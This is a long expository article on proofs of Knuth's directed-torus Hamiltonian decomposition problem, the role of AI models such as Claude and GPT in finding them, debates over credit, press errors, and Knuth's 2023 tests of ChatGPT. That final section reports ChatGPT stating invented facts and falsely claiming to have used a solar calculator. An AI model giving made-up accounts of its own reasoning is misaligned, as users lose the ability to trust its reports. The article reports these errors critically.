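With the exceptions described so far, cycle 1 usually moves up three lanes at a time. When m leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 6, this splits the lanes into three separate loops. For m = 10, the loops are 0, 2, 5, 8; 1, 4, 7; and 3, 6, 9. The other two cycles are still Hamiltonian, so there are five loops in all. This is consistent with the sign argument, which only requires an odd number, but the decomposition needs exactly three.

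For these values of m, Park adds another line of exceptions in layer 0, at i = 1. This changes the usual moves to 2 or 6 lanes and links the three loops. For m = 10, cycle 1 now goes through the lanes in the order 0, 2, 5, 1, 3, 9, 7, 4, 6, 8 and back to 0. Park also checked that the added line is necessary. Without it, but with the other adjustments for these values of m, two different lanes lead to the same lane and the rule fails.

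In Knuth's odd case, each return map was equivalent to an odometer. For even m, each return map is an odometer with a limited set of exceptions, and most of the paper is about tracking those exceptions.

Route E doesn't apply to m = 4. For that grid, Park prints a table with a choice for each of the 64 vertices, and anyone can follow each of the three cycles for 64 steps to confirm that it visits every vertex.

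Park also published a Lean formalization that covers the argument for odd m and the Route E construction for even m, so the even case had a machine-checked proof as well as several written ones. He says that large language models helped with the writing and coding, and that he verified all the mathematical content himself.

### What LEAP proved

A group at Google also worked on the even case. In *LEAP*, published in June, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) thank Michael Brenner, Honghao Lin, David Woodruff and Vahab Mirrokni for an informal proof, written in ordinary mathematical language rather than in Lean. Their construction is for even m from 10 upwards.

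LEAP is a system that uses general-purpose language models, mainly Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write proofs in Lean. It first tries to prove a statement directly and revises its attempts in response to Lean's error messages. If that fails, it proposes smaller statements that would together imply the original and tries to prove those. It saves every statement it proves for reuse elsewhere in the proof.

Kung and colleagues tested LEAP on one part of the informal proof, which concerns a function on an m × m board that describes how cycle 2, one of the three cycles, moves. LEAP proved that this function visits all m² squares in a single loop. The Lean theorem assumes that m/2 is at least 6, so it starts at m = 12 and leaves out m = 10.

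The informal proof of this part is about 20 pages long and has many cases. LEAP broke this existing proof into small steps and turned them into more than 5,000 lines of Lean code.

Kung and colleagues describe the theorem as a key subproblem. It does not cover cycles 0 and 1, and it assumes the function on the board instead of deriving it from a direction rule on the three-dimensional grid. It is therefore not a formal proof of the even case, and it does not by itself show that a decomposition exists for any even m.

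Some later descriptions suggest that the even case was still unsolved. In May 2026, two months after the first proofs, Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures library still listed Knuth's problem as open for even m above 2. On 31 August, Google (2026) announced that teams of AI agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash had solved seven open problems, including "Knuth's Cycles Conjecture", with a proof verified in Lean. The announcement doesn't specify which values of m this covers, but both the odd and even cases had been proved more than five months earlier.

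## From three dimensions to all dimensions, April to September 2026

Knuth's question extends to grids with any number of coordinates. The directed torus D_d(m) has m^d vertices, each with d coordinates modulo m, and d arcs lead out of each vertex, one per coordinate. A decomposition divides all the arcs into d Hamiltonian cycles. For d = 7 and m = 5, the torus has 78,125 vertices and 546,875 arcs.

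Between April and September 2026, Park extended his three-dimensional result to every d from 2 and every m from 3:

| Month | Dimension d | Side length m |
|---|---|---|
| April | 5 | odd |
| May | 7 | odd |
| May | every d from 2 | odd |
| June | every d from 2 | odd, with a shorter proof |
| September | every d from 2 | every m from 3 |

The theorem starts at m = 3 because the three-dimensional grid of side 2 has no decomposition.

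### Two dimensions in full

The two-dimensional solution contains the main idea of the later proofs. Cycle A bumps the second coordinate when the two coordinates add up to a multiple of m, and the first coordinate otherwise. Cycle B does the opposite. For m = 4, cycle A visits 00, 01, 11, 21, 31, 32, 02, 12, 22, 23, 33, 03, 13, 10, 20 and 30, then returns to 00.

The two arcs into any vertex come from vertices with the same coordinate sum. Cycle A bumps the same coordinate at both, so it uses exactly one of the two arcs and enters each vertex only once.

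Every step raises the sum by 1 modulo m. Cycle A therefore bumps the second coordinate once and the first m−1 times in every m steps, going from (i, j) to (i−1, j+1). It first returns to its starting vertex after m rounds of m steps, so it visits all m² vertices. Cycle B goes from (i, j) to (i+1, j−1) in each round and is Hamiltonian for the same reason. This works for odd and even m because 1 and m−1 are both coprime to m.

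### Dimensions 5 and 7

Park's *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 5-torus for odd modulus* (April 2026) used a rule in which every layer except one is uniform. In the remaining layer, we subtract 1 from the last coordinate so that the five coordinates sum to 0 modulo m. The permutation then depends only on which coordinates are 0. If four of them are 0, the fifth must be too, so only 27 of the 32 patterns of zeros can occur. Checking these 27 patterns shows that no cycle enters a vertex twice.

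The five return maps are equivalent under rotation of the coordinates, so Park only has to study one. That map acts on m⁴ positions, because four coordinates determine a vertex within a layer. He then follows m(m−1) of these positions and counts the returns between one and the next. For m = 5, this reduces 3,125 vertices to 625 positions and then to 20. The 20 positions form a single loop, and the numbers of returns add up to 625, so the cycle visits every vertex. The same argument covers every odd m ≥ 5, and for m = 3 Park lists all 81 positions in order.

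*Hamilton decompositions of the directed 7-torus at odd modulus via root-flat certificates* (Park, 2026) gives a more uniform method for seven dimensions when m is odd and at least 7. The method uses seven types of move, and in each layer no two cycles make the same type of move. Whether a cycle is Hamiltonian depends only on how many times it makes each type of move over the m layers.

One of these types always bumps the seventh coordinate. The number of times a cycle makes this move can't have a common factor with m, so it can't be 0. Only one cycle can make the move in each layer, so the seven cycles need at least seven layers, which is impossible when m is 3 or 5. Park found solutions for those two sizes by computer search. Their return maps have 729 and 15,625 positions, and he checked them with Lean.

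Decompositions in some higher dimensions follow from those in lower ones. In six dimensions, for example, we can split the coordinates into two groups of three. Each group gives a three-dimensional grid that decomposes into three cycles of length m³. Pairing each cycle from one group with a cycle from the other gives three two-dimensional grids of side m³, and each of these decomposes into two Hamiltonian cycles, for a total of six.

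A prime dimension can't be divided into equal groups in this way. Park expected dimension 11 to be harder, with a much larger table to check and a more complicated analysis of return maps. But later in May he proved the theorem for every dimension when m is odd. As Park (2026) explains in *Short Second Proof of the Odd-Modulus Directed Torus Hamilton Decomposition Theorem*, the May proof started from dimensions 2, 3, 5 and 7 and included a rule that leads from dimension b to dimension 2b+1, so dimension 11 follows from dimension 5.

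### Splitting a coordinate

The shorter proof from June replaces these separate constructions with one operation. Park starts with a ring of m vertices and d parallel arcs from each vertex to the next. This ring decomposes easily into d cycles, each using its own arc between consecutive vertices.

Next, we split the ring's only coordinate x into two coordinates, u and z, with u + z = x modulo m. Each old vertex becomes m new vertices. A cycle that used to raise x must now raise either u or z. At every old vertex, we choose half of the cycles, rounded down, to raise z, and the others raise u. We make the same choice at all m new vertices that come from the same old vertex.

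If we ignore z, each cycle still follows its old route. After one pass along that route, z has risen by the number of vertices where we chose the cycle, which we call the cycle's shift. If the shift has no common factor with m, the cycle repeats its old route m times before z returns to its starting value, so it visits every new vertex. Otherwise it breaks into several loops.

The two-dimensional construction is the simplest case. It starts from a ring with two parallel arcs and uses cycle A at vertex 0 and cycle B at every other vertex. The shifts are 1 and m−1.

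Each further split adds one coordinate. After d−1 splits, every coordinate has just one arc at each vertex, and the result is D_d(m).

We can use this method to build a solution to Knuth's problem for m = 3. The ring has three parallel arcs, and the first split separates k from a coordinate that still has two arcs. We choose cycle 0 to raise k at vertex 0 of the ring, cycle 1 at vertex 1 and cycle 2 at vertex 2. Each shift is 1, so each cycle visits all nine vertices of the new grid. The second split divides the remaining double coordinate into i and j. One choice that works gives this rule, where s is again the layer:

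| Layer | Condition | Cycle 0 bumps | Cycle 1 bumps | Cycle 2 bumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | any k | k | i | j |
| s = 1 | k = 0 | i | k | j |
| s = 1 | k ≠ 0 | j | k | i |
| s = 2 | k = 0 | i | j | k |
| s = 2 | k ≠ 0 | j | i | k |

Cycle 0 bumps j four times on its nine-step route, cycle 1 once and cycle 2 four times. None of these shifts is a multiple of 3, so each cycle visits all 27 vertices. Starting from 000, each reaches 210 after nine steps and 120 after 18, then returns to 000 after 27.

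### Shifts of 1 and 2

We still have to choose the cycles so that every shift is suitable. Two cycles that share a set of m vertices can have shifts 1 and m−1, as in two dimensions. Three cycles can have shifts 1, 1 and m−2, if we choose one cycle at one vertex, another at a second vertex, and the third everywhere else. Modulo m, each of these shifts is 1, −1 or −2. We can divide any larger number of cycles on a ring into pairs and at most one group of three.

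Later splits are harder because different cycles share arcs at different vertices, so a cycle's shift is a total from several places. The new vertices still come in sets of m at which the same cycles are available. Park can therefore make the same choice at m−2 vertices of each set and adjust it at the other two. Each set then contributes between −2 and 2, modulo m, to a cycle's shift. He proves that he can always choose adjustments that make each total 1, −1, 2 or −2. If m is odd, none of these has a common factor with m, so every split succeeds.

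If m is even, every shift must be odd, so 2 no longer works. This blocks the first split in three dimensions. At each of the m vertices of the ring, we choose one of the three cycles, so the three shifts add up to m. But three odd numbers can't add up to an even number. Park used this example to show that his selection method fails for every even m, and in June he described the general even case as open.

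### Even m in an even number of dimensions

With an even number of cycles, we can divide them all into pairs with shifts 1 and −1. The first split then works, but a careless choice can make a later split impossible.

Suppose there are six cycles, A to F, and three of them raise z at each vertex. If we choose A, C and E at vertex 0 of the ring and B, D and F at every other vertex, all six shifts are suitable. But then A, C and E share z-raising arcs only with each other, as do B, D and F. When we split z, each group of three has the same parity problem as before.

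We can avoid this by choosing A, D and E at vertex 0; B, C and F at vertex 1; and B, D and F elsewhere. The shifts stay the same, but the groups now overlap and link all six cycles. Park proves that a split with suitable shifts exists for even m exactly when each set of linked cycles has an even number of members. He also shows how to preserve this condition from one split to the next, which settles every even dimension for every even m starting at 4.

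### One loop too many

For even m and odd d, the number of cycles is odd from the beginning. In September, Park solved this by temporarily adding one loop. For odd d ≥ 7, he starts with three coordinates and several parallel arcs in each direction. All but one of the d cycles are Hamiltonian, and the remaining one consists of two loops. This gives d+1 loops, an even number, so he can split the coordinates as before, with each loop staying in one piece through every split.

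Finally, he repairs the cycle that is still split into two loops. The sign argument from three dimensions also applies to every odd d, so exchanging arcs between two cycles at a time can't complete the repair. Instead, he rearranges the arcs of three cycles together.

Park works out this repair in three dimensions, before he splits any coordinates. It changes the order in which the loops join up. It has the same effect in higher dimensions only if the splits preserve the order in which each loop visits the vertices that the repair will change. He does this by putting all the additional steps of a longer loop between two consecutive visits to these vertices. The same repair then joins the loops correctly, however many coordinates he has added.

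For D₇(4), he begins with a grid of 64 vertices. Six cycles visit all 64, and the seventh has two loops of 32 vertices each. Four splits turn this into a seven-dimensional grid with 16,384 vertices, where six cycles are Hamiltonian and the seventh has two loops of 8,192. The repair changes the choices at only 39 vertices. In general, it changes the choices at m³ − m² − 4m + 7 vertices, regardless of d.

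This method starts at dimension 7 because it needs at least four cycles besides the three in the repair. For dimension 5, Park uses a separate construction that gradually joins small loops into larger ones, with a different starting arrangement for m = 4.

The repair also gives a new three-dimensional rule for every even m from 4, including m = 4, which needed its own table in Park's earlier proof. Only layer 0 is irregular. Its vertices have the permutation 012 unless exactly one coordinate is 0. In that case, we look at the next coordinate in the cyclic order i, j, k, i:

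| Coordinate equal to 0 | Next coordinate is 1 | Next coordinate is m−1 | Next coordinate has another value |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | 201 | 120 | 021 |
| j | 201 | 120 | 210 |
| k | 201 | 120 | 102 |

The other layers are uniform. If m isn't divisible by 3, one of them has the permutation 120 and the rest have 201. If m is divisible by 3, one has 120, three have 201 and the rest have 012.

The three cycles are the same route with the coordinates rotated. Claude tried a similar design in exploration 27, with one irregular layer and three rotated cycles, but gave it up when it couldn't remove the conflicts. Claude's version used the permutation 012 in all the other layers, which made a repair inside the irregular layer impossible. Park's rule avoids this problem by using different permutations in the other layers.

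### AI assistance and Lean

Park reports substantial help from AI models on the five-dimensional proof. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro helped explore the proof and design the table for the irregular layer, GPT-5.5 Codex helped draft the Lean code, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 helped with the writing. Park gives a similar account for dimension 7, where GPT-5.5 Pro also worked on the tables that set how often each cycle makes each type of move.

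The models contributed more to the May proof, which covers every dimension when m is odd. Park describes that paper as an extended collaboration with GPT-5.5 Pro, which proposed constructions and proofs and drafted much of the text. Park chose the problem, divided it into cases, decided to use the rule from b to 2b+1, and chose which of the model's suggestions to keep. He didn't list the model as an author, and he took responsibility for the result.

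GPT-5.5 Pro also proposed splitting coordinates after Park asked for a shorter argument. Its first version relied on a false general claim about choosing suitable shifts. In a counterexample for m = 3, both options at each of the three places to make a choice belong to the same cycle, so that cycle's shift is always 3. Park corrected the claim by requiring each set of m vertices to offer the same list of distinct cycles.

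Lean has checked the theorems for odd m in dimension 5, in dimension 7, and in every dimension by the June method. The check for dimension 7 was particularly useful because the solutions for m = 3 and 5 were too large to print. Park later published a Lean proof for grids of every dimension, which also relies on the compiled calculations described earlier.

### Unequal side lengths

All these results require every coordinate to have the same length. Splitting can't produce unequal lengths, because u and z both run modulo m, like the coordinate they replace.

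With unequal lengths, even one Hamiltonian cycle may not exist, as we saw for the product of a 3-cycle and a 4-cycle. That product does contain two Hamiltonian paths with no arc in common:

- 13, 10, 11, 12, 22, 23, 20, 21, 01, 02, 03, 00
- 10, 20, 00, 01, 11, 21, 22, 02, 12, 13, 23, 03

Together they use 22 of the 24 arcs, so a digraph can come very close to a decomposition without having any Hamiltonian cycle. The product of a 3-cycle and a 6-cycle does have a Hamiltonian cycle, but it has no decomposition.

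Darijani and her colleagues had conjectured that every finite abelian Cayley digraph with two generators has two arc-disjoint Hamiltonian paths. In these digraphs, the order of addition doesn't matter and each vertex has two outgoing arcs. In May 2026, *Two Arc-Disjoint Hamiltonian Paths in Finite Two-Generated Abelian Cayley Digraphs* addressed this problem and described products of three directed cycles as the remaining case for products.

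In October, *Arc-disjoint Hamiltonian paths in Cayley digraphs with a normal difference subgroup* (Park, 2026) extended the two-generator result to some groups where the order of the operations matters. It also showed that one choice of generators for the symmetries of a square, a group of eight elements, allows a Hamiltonian path but not two that share no arcs.

### What remains open

For equal side lengths, the September theorem settles whether decompositions exist, but it doesn't give a short formula for every dimension. To find the next vertex on one of Park's cycles, we may have to reconstruct the choices from each split. For even m and odd d ≥ 7, he bounds the number of patterns in these choices, but leaves open how quickly a computer could find and apply the right pattern when m is large. In three dimensions, the known rules need only a few comparisons.

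The current repair changes about m³ vertices, almost all of a three-dimensional grid when m is large. Park asks whether a suitable repair could change only about m² vertices, and whether one starting arrangement could cover dimension 5 along with the higher odd dimensions.

No general criterion is known yet for when a product of three or more directed cycles with unequal lengths decomposes. The same question arises for other abelian Cayley digraphs. Suppose the vertices have d coordinates modulo m, as in the torus, but the arcs add other fixed vectors. If there are d vectors and they form a basis, meaning that every vertex is a sum of multiples of them in exactly one way modulo m, then a change of coordinates turns the digraph into D_d(m), so it decomposes. With more vectors, the digraph decomposes if they can be divided into bases, because each basis gives its own set of Hamiltonian cycles.

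This division isn't always possible. Park's example has two coordinates modulo 30 and the vectors (1, 0), (15, 16), (10, 21) and (6, 25). Together the vectors reach every vertex, but no two form a basis. For instance, the first two reach only vertices whose second coordinate is even. The theorem therefore doesn't determine whether this digraph has a decomposition, and Park leaves open which other sets of vectors his method could cover.

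## How much of the credit belongs to Claude

Park proved the theorem for every dimension, but the public argument over credit was about the rule for odd m in three dimensions. On 3 March 2026 a Hacker News reader called the opening of Knuth's note misleading, saying that Claude had only generated examples and that Knuth had then generalized them into a proof.

Claude came up with the generalization. Its program takes the grid's side length, m, as a parameter and applies the same six cases for any odd m. Knuth proved that these cases always work.

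### Who did what

| Contribution | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Posed the problem and solved m = 3 | Knuth |
| Found decompositions for m = 4 to 16 by computer | Stappers |
| Decided to try Claude, restarted it and reminded it to keep records | Stappers |
| Chose the approaches, wrote the search programs and found the rule | Claude |
| Tested the rule for every odd m from 3 to 101 | Stappers |
| Proved the rule correct | Knuth |
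| Checked the proof in Lean | Morrison |

Knuth credits Stappers with the "gumption" to put the question to Claude. Stappers also kept the session going. *Claudes Cycles Final Version* (2026), a set of slides about the episode, labels each stage as human or AI and lists Stappers's coaching as a stage after Claude's exploration. But he coached Claude during the exploration, so the hour that produced the rule wasn't purely Claude's work.

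Whether Claude "solved" the odd case depends partly on what counts as a solution. Knuth had asked for a general decomposition, and Claude supplied one. Some Hacker News readers therefore argued that the rule was the solution and the proof only confirmed it, while another objected that Claude had found an algorithm but no proof. The rule was a conjecture until Knuth proved it, although Stappers's tests had made it very plausible.

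The timing suggests that finding the rule was harder than proving it. Knuth had worked on the problem for several weeks without finding a rule. He heard about Claude's on 27 February and had a proof for all three cycles by 2 March.

Stappers didn't ask Claude to prove its rule, and once it had solved the odd case he asked it to continue with even m. The lack of a proof therefore doesn't mean that Claude was unable to write one.

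### The case for creative problem solving

Knuth called the result a dramatic advance in "creative problem solving" and Claude's plan of attack "quite admirable". He wrote that Claude found its solution "by deducing where to look".

The best evidence that Claude did more than try candidates is its choice of representation. Claude introduced layers, which the prompt hadn't mentioned, and a search that had been too slow in exploration 2 then took 0.1 seconds. The same coordinates later revealed the pattern that led to the rule. A program that only tried more candidates would have kept the original description of the problem.

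Claude also abandoned approaches that seemed to be working. Simulated annealing was still producing solutions when Claude decided that more of them wouldn't lead to a general rule. The near miss in exploration 27 must have been even harder to abandon, because so few vertices had conflicts. Claude then used deduction, not just search, to argue that many possible repairs could not work. However, Knuth doesn't reproduce the argument, so readers can't judge how rigorous it was.

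Finally, Claude returned to a solution it had found ten explorations earlier and asked for the first time which coordinates the solution's choices depended on. It already had the data it needed to answer this.

Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) offers a useful standard for assigning credit. It describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured a formula in particle physics. Human physicists had chosen the problem, identified the conditions worth studying and calculated the first cases by hand. The model simplified their results and spotted the pattern. Anthropic called this useful pattern recognition, but distinguished it from "the conceptual leap of knowing where to look".

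By this standard, Claude did more of the work than GPT-5.2 Pro did. It generated its own small cases and chose the coordinates that made their pattern visible. Knuth had still chosen the problem and stated it precisely.

Some commentators went further than Knuth. logdew's *Claude Opus 4.6 Solved a 30-Year Problem* compares Claude to a research collaborator and says that Claude drew on a completely different area of mathematics. The comparison is reasonable, but the claim about a different area is not. Cayley digraphs are a standard setting for this kind of problem, and Park used the same layers in his independent proof, so a specialist might well have chosen Claude's representation.

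### The case for a smaller claim

Vipul Vaibhaw, who blogs as vaibhawvipul, gave a more cautious assessment on 8 March. He considered Claude's reframings of the problem mathematically non-trivial, but described Claude as "a very fast, creative collaborator that needs hand-holding". He pointed out that Claude hadn't made the discovery from scratch, since it was given an exact problem statement and a structured workflow.

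Knuth's problem was also unusually well suited to a model that can write and run programs. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) lists three conditions behind many recent successes of AI agents: a bounded domain, short evaluation loops and an automatic objective. One of its examples is AutoResearch, a system that edits a single file, runs it for at most five minutes and tries to improve one numerical score.

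The search for a direction rule meets all three conditions. There are only six choices at each vertex, each exploration was quick, and a short program can check whether a proposed decomposition is valid by following its three cycles. So Claude could fail 30 times in an hour and know each time that it had failed. Most mathematical research gives much less feedback. A mathematician may work for months on a proof without knowing whether the approach can succeed, and no program can check whether a new definition will be useful.

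The problem also has many solutions. A search can succeed by finding any of the 760 rules that Knuth later counted, or one of the others outside his class. Claude stopped at a rule that had passed five tests, without proving that it would keep working.

One Hacker News reader listed tireless trial and error among the main strengths of language models. Another replied that the persistence comes from the ordinary program that keeps calling the model. This is a fair point about persistence, but such a program doesn't decide what to try next. Claude made those decisions in Stappers's session, including the change to layers.

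Vaibhaw's strongest criticism is that Claude could search and match patterns but could "not yet build new abstractions". His evidence is that Claude failed to generalize its solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8. But the sign argument shows that the type of rule Claude found for odd m can't work for even m, so the even case is a harder test than it appears. For odd m, Claude did introduce an abstraction, the layered board. It was a familiar kind of abstraction, so the criticism is fair if "new" means new to mathematics.

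### Did the coaching matter?

Claude needed frequent attention. Stappers gave it about ten reminders, or more, in one hour, and also had to restart it. By comparison, Abdelmoneum and colleagues want their system to turn a research hypothesis into a finished manuscript with at most ten human interventions.

The content of these interventions matters more for credit than their number. Anthropic's roundup gives an example from First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had kept unpublished. OpenAI reported solving six of them with an internal model, but one of its prompts suggested trying a "BSS barrier type argument", a specific proof technique. Anthropic objected that such a hint greatly narrows the search.

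Knuth reports no comparable hint in the session on odd m. Stappers did recommend a solver, CP-SAT, in a later session on the even case. One Hacker News reader summarized the odd session as exploration "with careful human guidance". Another compared Stappers to a manager who occasionally checks that the work is continuing, which fits Knuth's account better.

The reminders may still have been necessary. Engineer's Codex, a newsletter for programmers, calls the request to document every exploration the "one key instruction". Claude's final step did depend on an earlier solution, and the restarts had already destroyed some results.

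The reruns by the Hacker News user lhl are the closest thing to a test of whether Claude needed Stappers. Two GPT models found rules for odd m with just a file of standing instructions, so the problem can be solved without regular reminders from a person. But Claude failed in its rerun, so it's unclear whether it could have succeeded without him.

Unlike Claude's session, GPT-5.4 Pro's proof for even m came from a single task, which Ho gave the model a few days later, and the result didn't need editing. But Claude's task was very different. Claude had to find an unknown rule without knowing which approach would lead to it, whereas *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles* explains why a known rule works and builds on Knuth's account of the layers. The proof is good evidence that a model could sustain a long mathematical argument without supervision in March 2026, but much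 weaker evidence about whether Claude's search needed supervision.

### Was the rule hard to find?

Claude's final program is very short. A Hacker News commenter on Knuth's note thought a computer could have found the program by trying combinations of simple operations. We can check how large such a search would be.

Roughly 10²¹ rules depend only on whether each of i, j and s is 0, m−1 or another value. Only 760 of them work for all odd m, so a rule chosen at random has about one chance in 10¹⁸ of being correct.

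The search is much smaller if we know the pattern from exploration 30, where the permutation within each layer depends on only one coordinate. If that coordinate is j, one cycle must bump j throughout the layer, and there are three ways to choose that cycle. The other two cycles can bump i and k in either order for each of the three kinds of j, which gives 2³ = 8 possibilities. That makes 24 options if the permutation depends on j, and another 24 if it depends on i. Six uniform options appear in both lists, which leaves 42 different options.

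Layer 0 has these 42 options, as do layer m−1 and the layers between them, taken together. This gives 42³ = 74,088 rules, including both Claude's and Reitbauer's. A computer could test them all on the 27-vertex grid within seconds, then try the successful ones on larger grids.

The reader was right that a simple search could find the rule, but only for someone who already knew what kind of rule to look for, which Claude had to discover first.

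Knuth found that about one in six decompositions of the 27-vertex grid extends to every odd m. Anyone who knew his extension procedure could therefore solve the odd case by generating a few decompositions and trying to extend each one. But Knuth defined this procedure after seeing Claude's rule.

The same applies to Knuth's remark that he would have found Reitbauer's simpler rule himself by looking carefully through all 760 solutions. He could list those solutions only because Claude's rule had shown him which class to count. His remark is evidence that the simplest rule was easy to find after Claude's, not that he was about to solve the problem without Claude.

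Several people and models could probably have solved the problem in early 2026. Park was already preparing his own proof when Knuth's note appeared, and lhl's reruns produced other rules for odd m. This makes Claude's result less exceptional, but it doesn't reduce Claude's credit for finding the rule.

### Was the answer in the training data?

Another reader of Knuth's note dismissed Claude's solution as "part of the training set" without naming a source. Outsiders can't search Claude's training data to check this, but they can look for an earlier publication that contains the rule.

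Park surveyed the literature for his March paper and again for his September paper, which gives his proof for every dimension. Besides the work described earlier, he cites Bogdanowicz, who studied decompositions into directed cycles of equal length and constructions of single Hamiltonian cycles. He also cites Stong's theorems on directed products in which every link runs both ways. Park credits neither Bogdanowicz nor Stong with a decomposition of D₃(m) into Hamiltonian cycles, and the three-dimensional constructions he cites are all from 2026.

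The paper on Hamiltonian paths that Aquino-Michaels pointed out to Knuth doesn't contain a solution either. An obscure source with a rule for all odd m could still exist, but nobody has identified one.

The course of the session also makes it unlikely that Claude simply recalled the answer. A model that remembered it would have had little reason to try so many approaches that failed, or to study a solution found by simulated annealing. This argument relies on Knuth's account, which is selective, but nothing in that account suggests that the answer appeared without earlier work leading to it.

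Claude's general knowledge, including the notation for Cayley digraphs and methods such as depth-first search and simulated annealing, came from training. Knuth's draft was publicly available, so Claude may have encountered the question before, but the draft asked for a general rule and didn't contain one. Mathematicians also solve new problems with methods they learned from others, so relying on earlier work in this way doesn't make the rule any less Claude's discovery.

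### Aquino-Michaels and two models working together

Aquino-Michaels found his rules for odd and even m with GPT and Claude, which shared their data. His paper, *Completing Claude's cycles*, calls the method "multi-agent structured exploration" in its subtitle. An agent here is a model that works through a task over many steps, for example by writing programs and using their results to decide what to do next.

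According to Knuth, the two models had complementary skills. He compares the method to Reitbauer's but doesn't say which model contributed which idea, so we can't tell from his account how to divide the credit between them.

Knuth thought the best part of the paper was its analysis of how the models worked together. He wrote that this analysis had "potentially significant implications" for how people tackle new problems. The rule for even m shows that the method worked in practice.

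Two models could plausibly do better than one. In lhl's separate reruns, Claude tried more approaches, while the GPT models found solutions. If this difference is typical, one model could supply ideas and another develop them, but one run per model is too few to tell.

Abdelmoneum and colleagues made related observations while building a system of 23 specialized agents for writing research papers. A single agent tended to settle too quickly on a generic plan. The plans improved when several agents debated them, particularly when each had a different goal.

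They also found that when the agents working on theory and those working on experiments shared too much too early, both groups adopted the same framing and inherited each other's blind spots. The system therefore lets them exchange information only at certain points. These observations come from developing one system in a different field, but they suggest that how agents share data can matter as much as whether they share it.

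Aquino-Michaels's success alone doesn't show that using two models caused it. Knuth had already published the layers and a proof for odd m, and new models were appearing at the same time. GPT-5.3-codex had also produced a working rule for even m in Ho's project, without Claude. A proper comparison would test each model alone and the pair together on the same problem, with the same instructions and time, often enough to measure how frequently each succeeds. The pair would have to succeed more often than either model alone.

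The agents in a team don't have to use different models either. In August, Google reported on agents that ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash, collaborated, and criticized each other's work. Several proofs were already public by then, so this is weak evidence about discovery, but it suggests a team can be useful without combining GPT and Claude.

### Errors in the press coverage

Some headlines made the problem sound much older than it was. logdew's headline calls it a "30-Year Problem", and the article cites a post with a similar title in the newsletter Valeman. logdew also says that Knuth had worked on the problem for decades, but later in the same article correctly says weeks. The number may come from Volume 4 of Knuth's book, which the article says had remained unfinished for nearly 30 years.

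Other reports gave the impression that Claude had solved the problem for every m, partly because Knuth's opening paragraph says that Claude solved it and doesn't mention the restriction to odd m. Willison (2026) quoted only that paragraph on 3 March, and John Gruber did the same five days later in Daring Fireball's *Donald Knuth on Claude Opus Solving a Computer Science Problem* (2026). Knuth's 2 March revision already stated further down that the even case remained open.

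Veit Schiele, in cusy's *Don Knuth names his latest work after Claude.ai*, wrote on 7 March that the problem "could be solved – in just one hour" with Claude. The problem had been solved for every m above 2 by then, but Claude had found only the rule for odd m in that hour. logdew mentions the restriction to odd m, but refers to even "dimensions" instead of even side lengths, which is wrong because the grid always has three dimensions.

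AI Beat (2026) makes a few errors that affect the division of credit. It says that Knuth asked Stappers to try Claude, but Knuth credits Stappers with that idea. It also attributes Stappers's computer solutions to Knuth. Finally, it calls the 31 explorations "exchanges", which makes them sound like 31 rounds of conversation, but Claude usually ran two or three test programs between reminders.

AI Beat also equates Claude's successful construction with the modular m-ary Gray code. Claude built that code in exploration 4, and it led to a dead end. logdew credits Claude with recognizing it as a known Gray code, but Knuth made that connection.

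AI Productivity's *Donald Knuth Credits Claude Opus 4.6 With Solving a Math Problem* gives Knuth's age as 87, but he was born on 10 January 1938 and had turned 88 the month before Claude found the rule.

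## Knuth's view of generative AI, 2023 to December 2026

Knuth had put his opinions about generative AI on record three years before he wrote that he would have to revise them. On 7 April 2023 he tested ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, with twenty questions as part of a correspondence with Stephen Wolfram, whose company makes the mathematical software Mathematica. Knuth (2023) later posted an account online, with the unedited questions and answers and his comments on each answer.

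Knuth thought of the questions while cycling home and asked a graduate student to put them to ChatGPT. Most of them tested different skills, because he wanted to see what form the answers would take and didn't need the answers themselves. One asked for a recipe using blueberries, granola and wonton skin, and another for a sonnet that was also a haiku. The student told him that GPT-4, a newer model, did even better than the version he could use.

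### What Knuth praised and what he faulted

Knuth admired ChatGPT's prose, which he thought "way better than 99% of copy that people actually write". He was also impressed that ChatGPT could follow a conversation. It correctly identified what "you" and "that" referred to when he asked "Why did you say that?" He found the responses extremely impressive overall and some astonishing.

Many of the answers were wrong, however:

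| Question | ChatGPT's answer | Knuth's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Why does Mathematica give the wrong value for Binomial[-1,-1]? | Mathematica returns 0, but the value is undefined | Mathematica returns 1, and the correct value is 0 |
| How many chapters are in Leon Uris's novel *The Haj*? | 51 and an epilogue | It has 77 and no epilogue |
| Write a sentence that contains only five-letter words | A sentence of eight words | Only five of them have five letters |
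| Write an essay without the word "the" | An essay about language | Only the first paragraph obeys the rule |
| What did Churchill think of Alan Turing? | Quotes a 1941 letter about Bletchley Park | The letter is probably an invention |
| Will the NASDAQ rise on Saturday? | It is difficult to predict | Stock markets are closed on Saturdays |

ChatGPT's answer about *The Haj* looked especially convincing. It gave the novel three parts with 18, 17 and 16 chapters, which correctly add up to 51. Knuth thought only someone who knew the book would doubt these "facts", because the tone was so confident. He made a small slip in his correction, writing that the novel has four parts and then listing five.

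Another of Knuth's questions came from his father. In 1968, before a trip to Japan, his father asked the early chatbot ELIZA where and when the sun would be directly overhead there on 4 July, and ELIZA replied, "Why do you ask?" ChatGPT answered the same question by naming the city of Kagoshima and, when Knuth asked why, said that it had used a solar calculator. Knuth couldn't check the answer himself, but his correspondent Peter Weigel pointed out that Kagoshima is too far north for the sun ever to be directly overhead. A working solar calculator would not have given that answer, so ChatGPT's explanation was unreliable too.

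When ChatGPT offered a brute force method for finding prime numbers as an example of an ugly algorithm, Knuth also noticed that it confused generating primes with testing whether a given number is prime. He called this "surface-only understanding of buzzwords". After reading a newspaper report that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about a real law professor, he asked how anyone could train an AI to tell such convincing lies.

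### "Emphatically not for me"

At the end of his letter, Knuth told Wolfram that he would leave such research to others and devote his own time to concepts that are "authentic and trustworthy". He considered the topic too important to ignore completely, but "emphatically not for me". He asked Wolfram to reply only about binomial coefficients, because he had already spent far too much time on ChatGPT.

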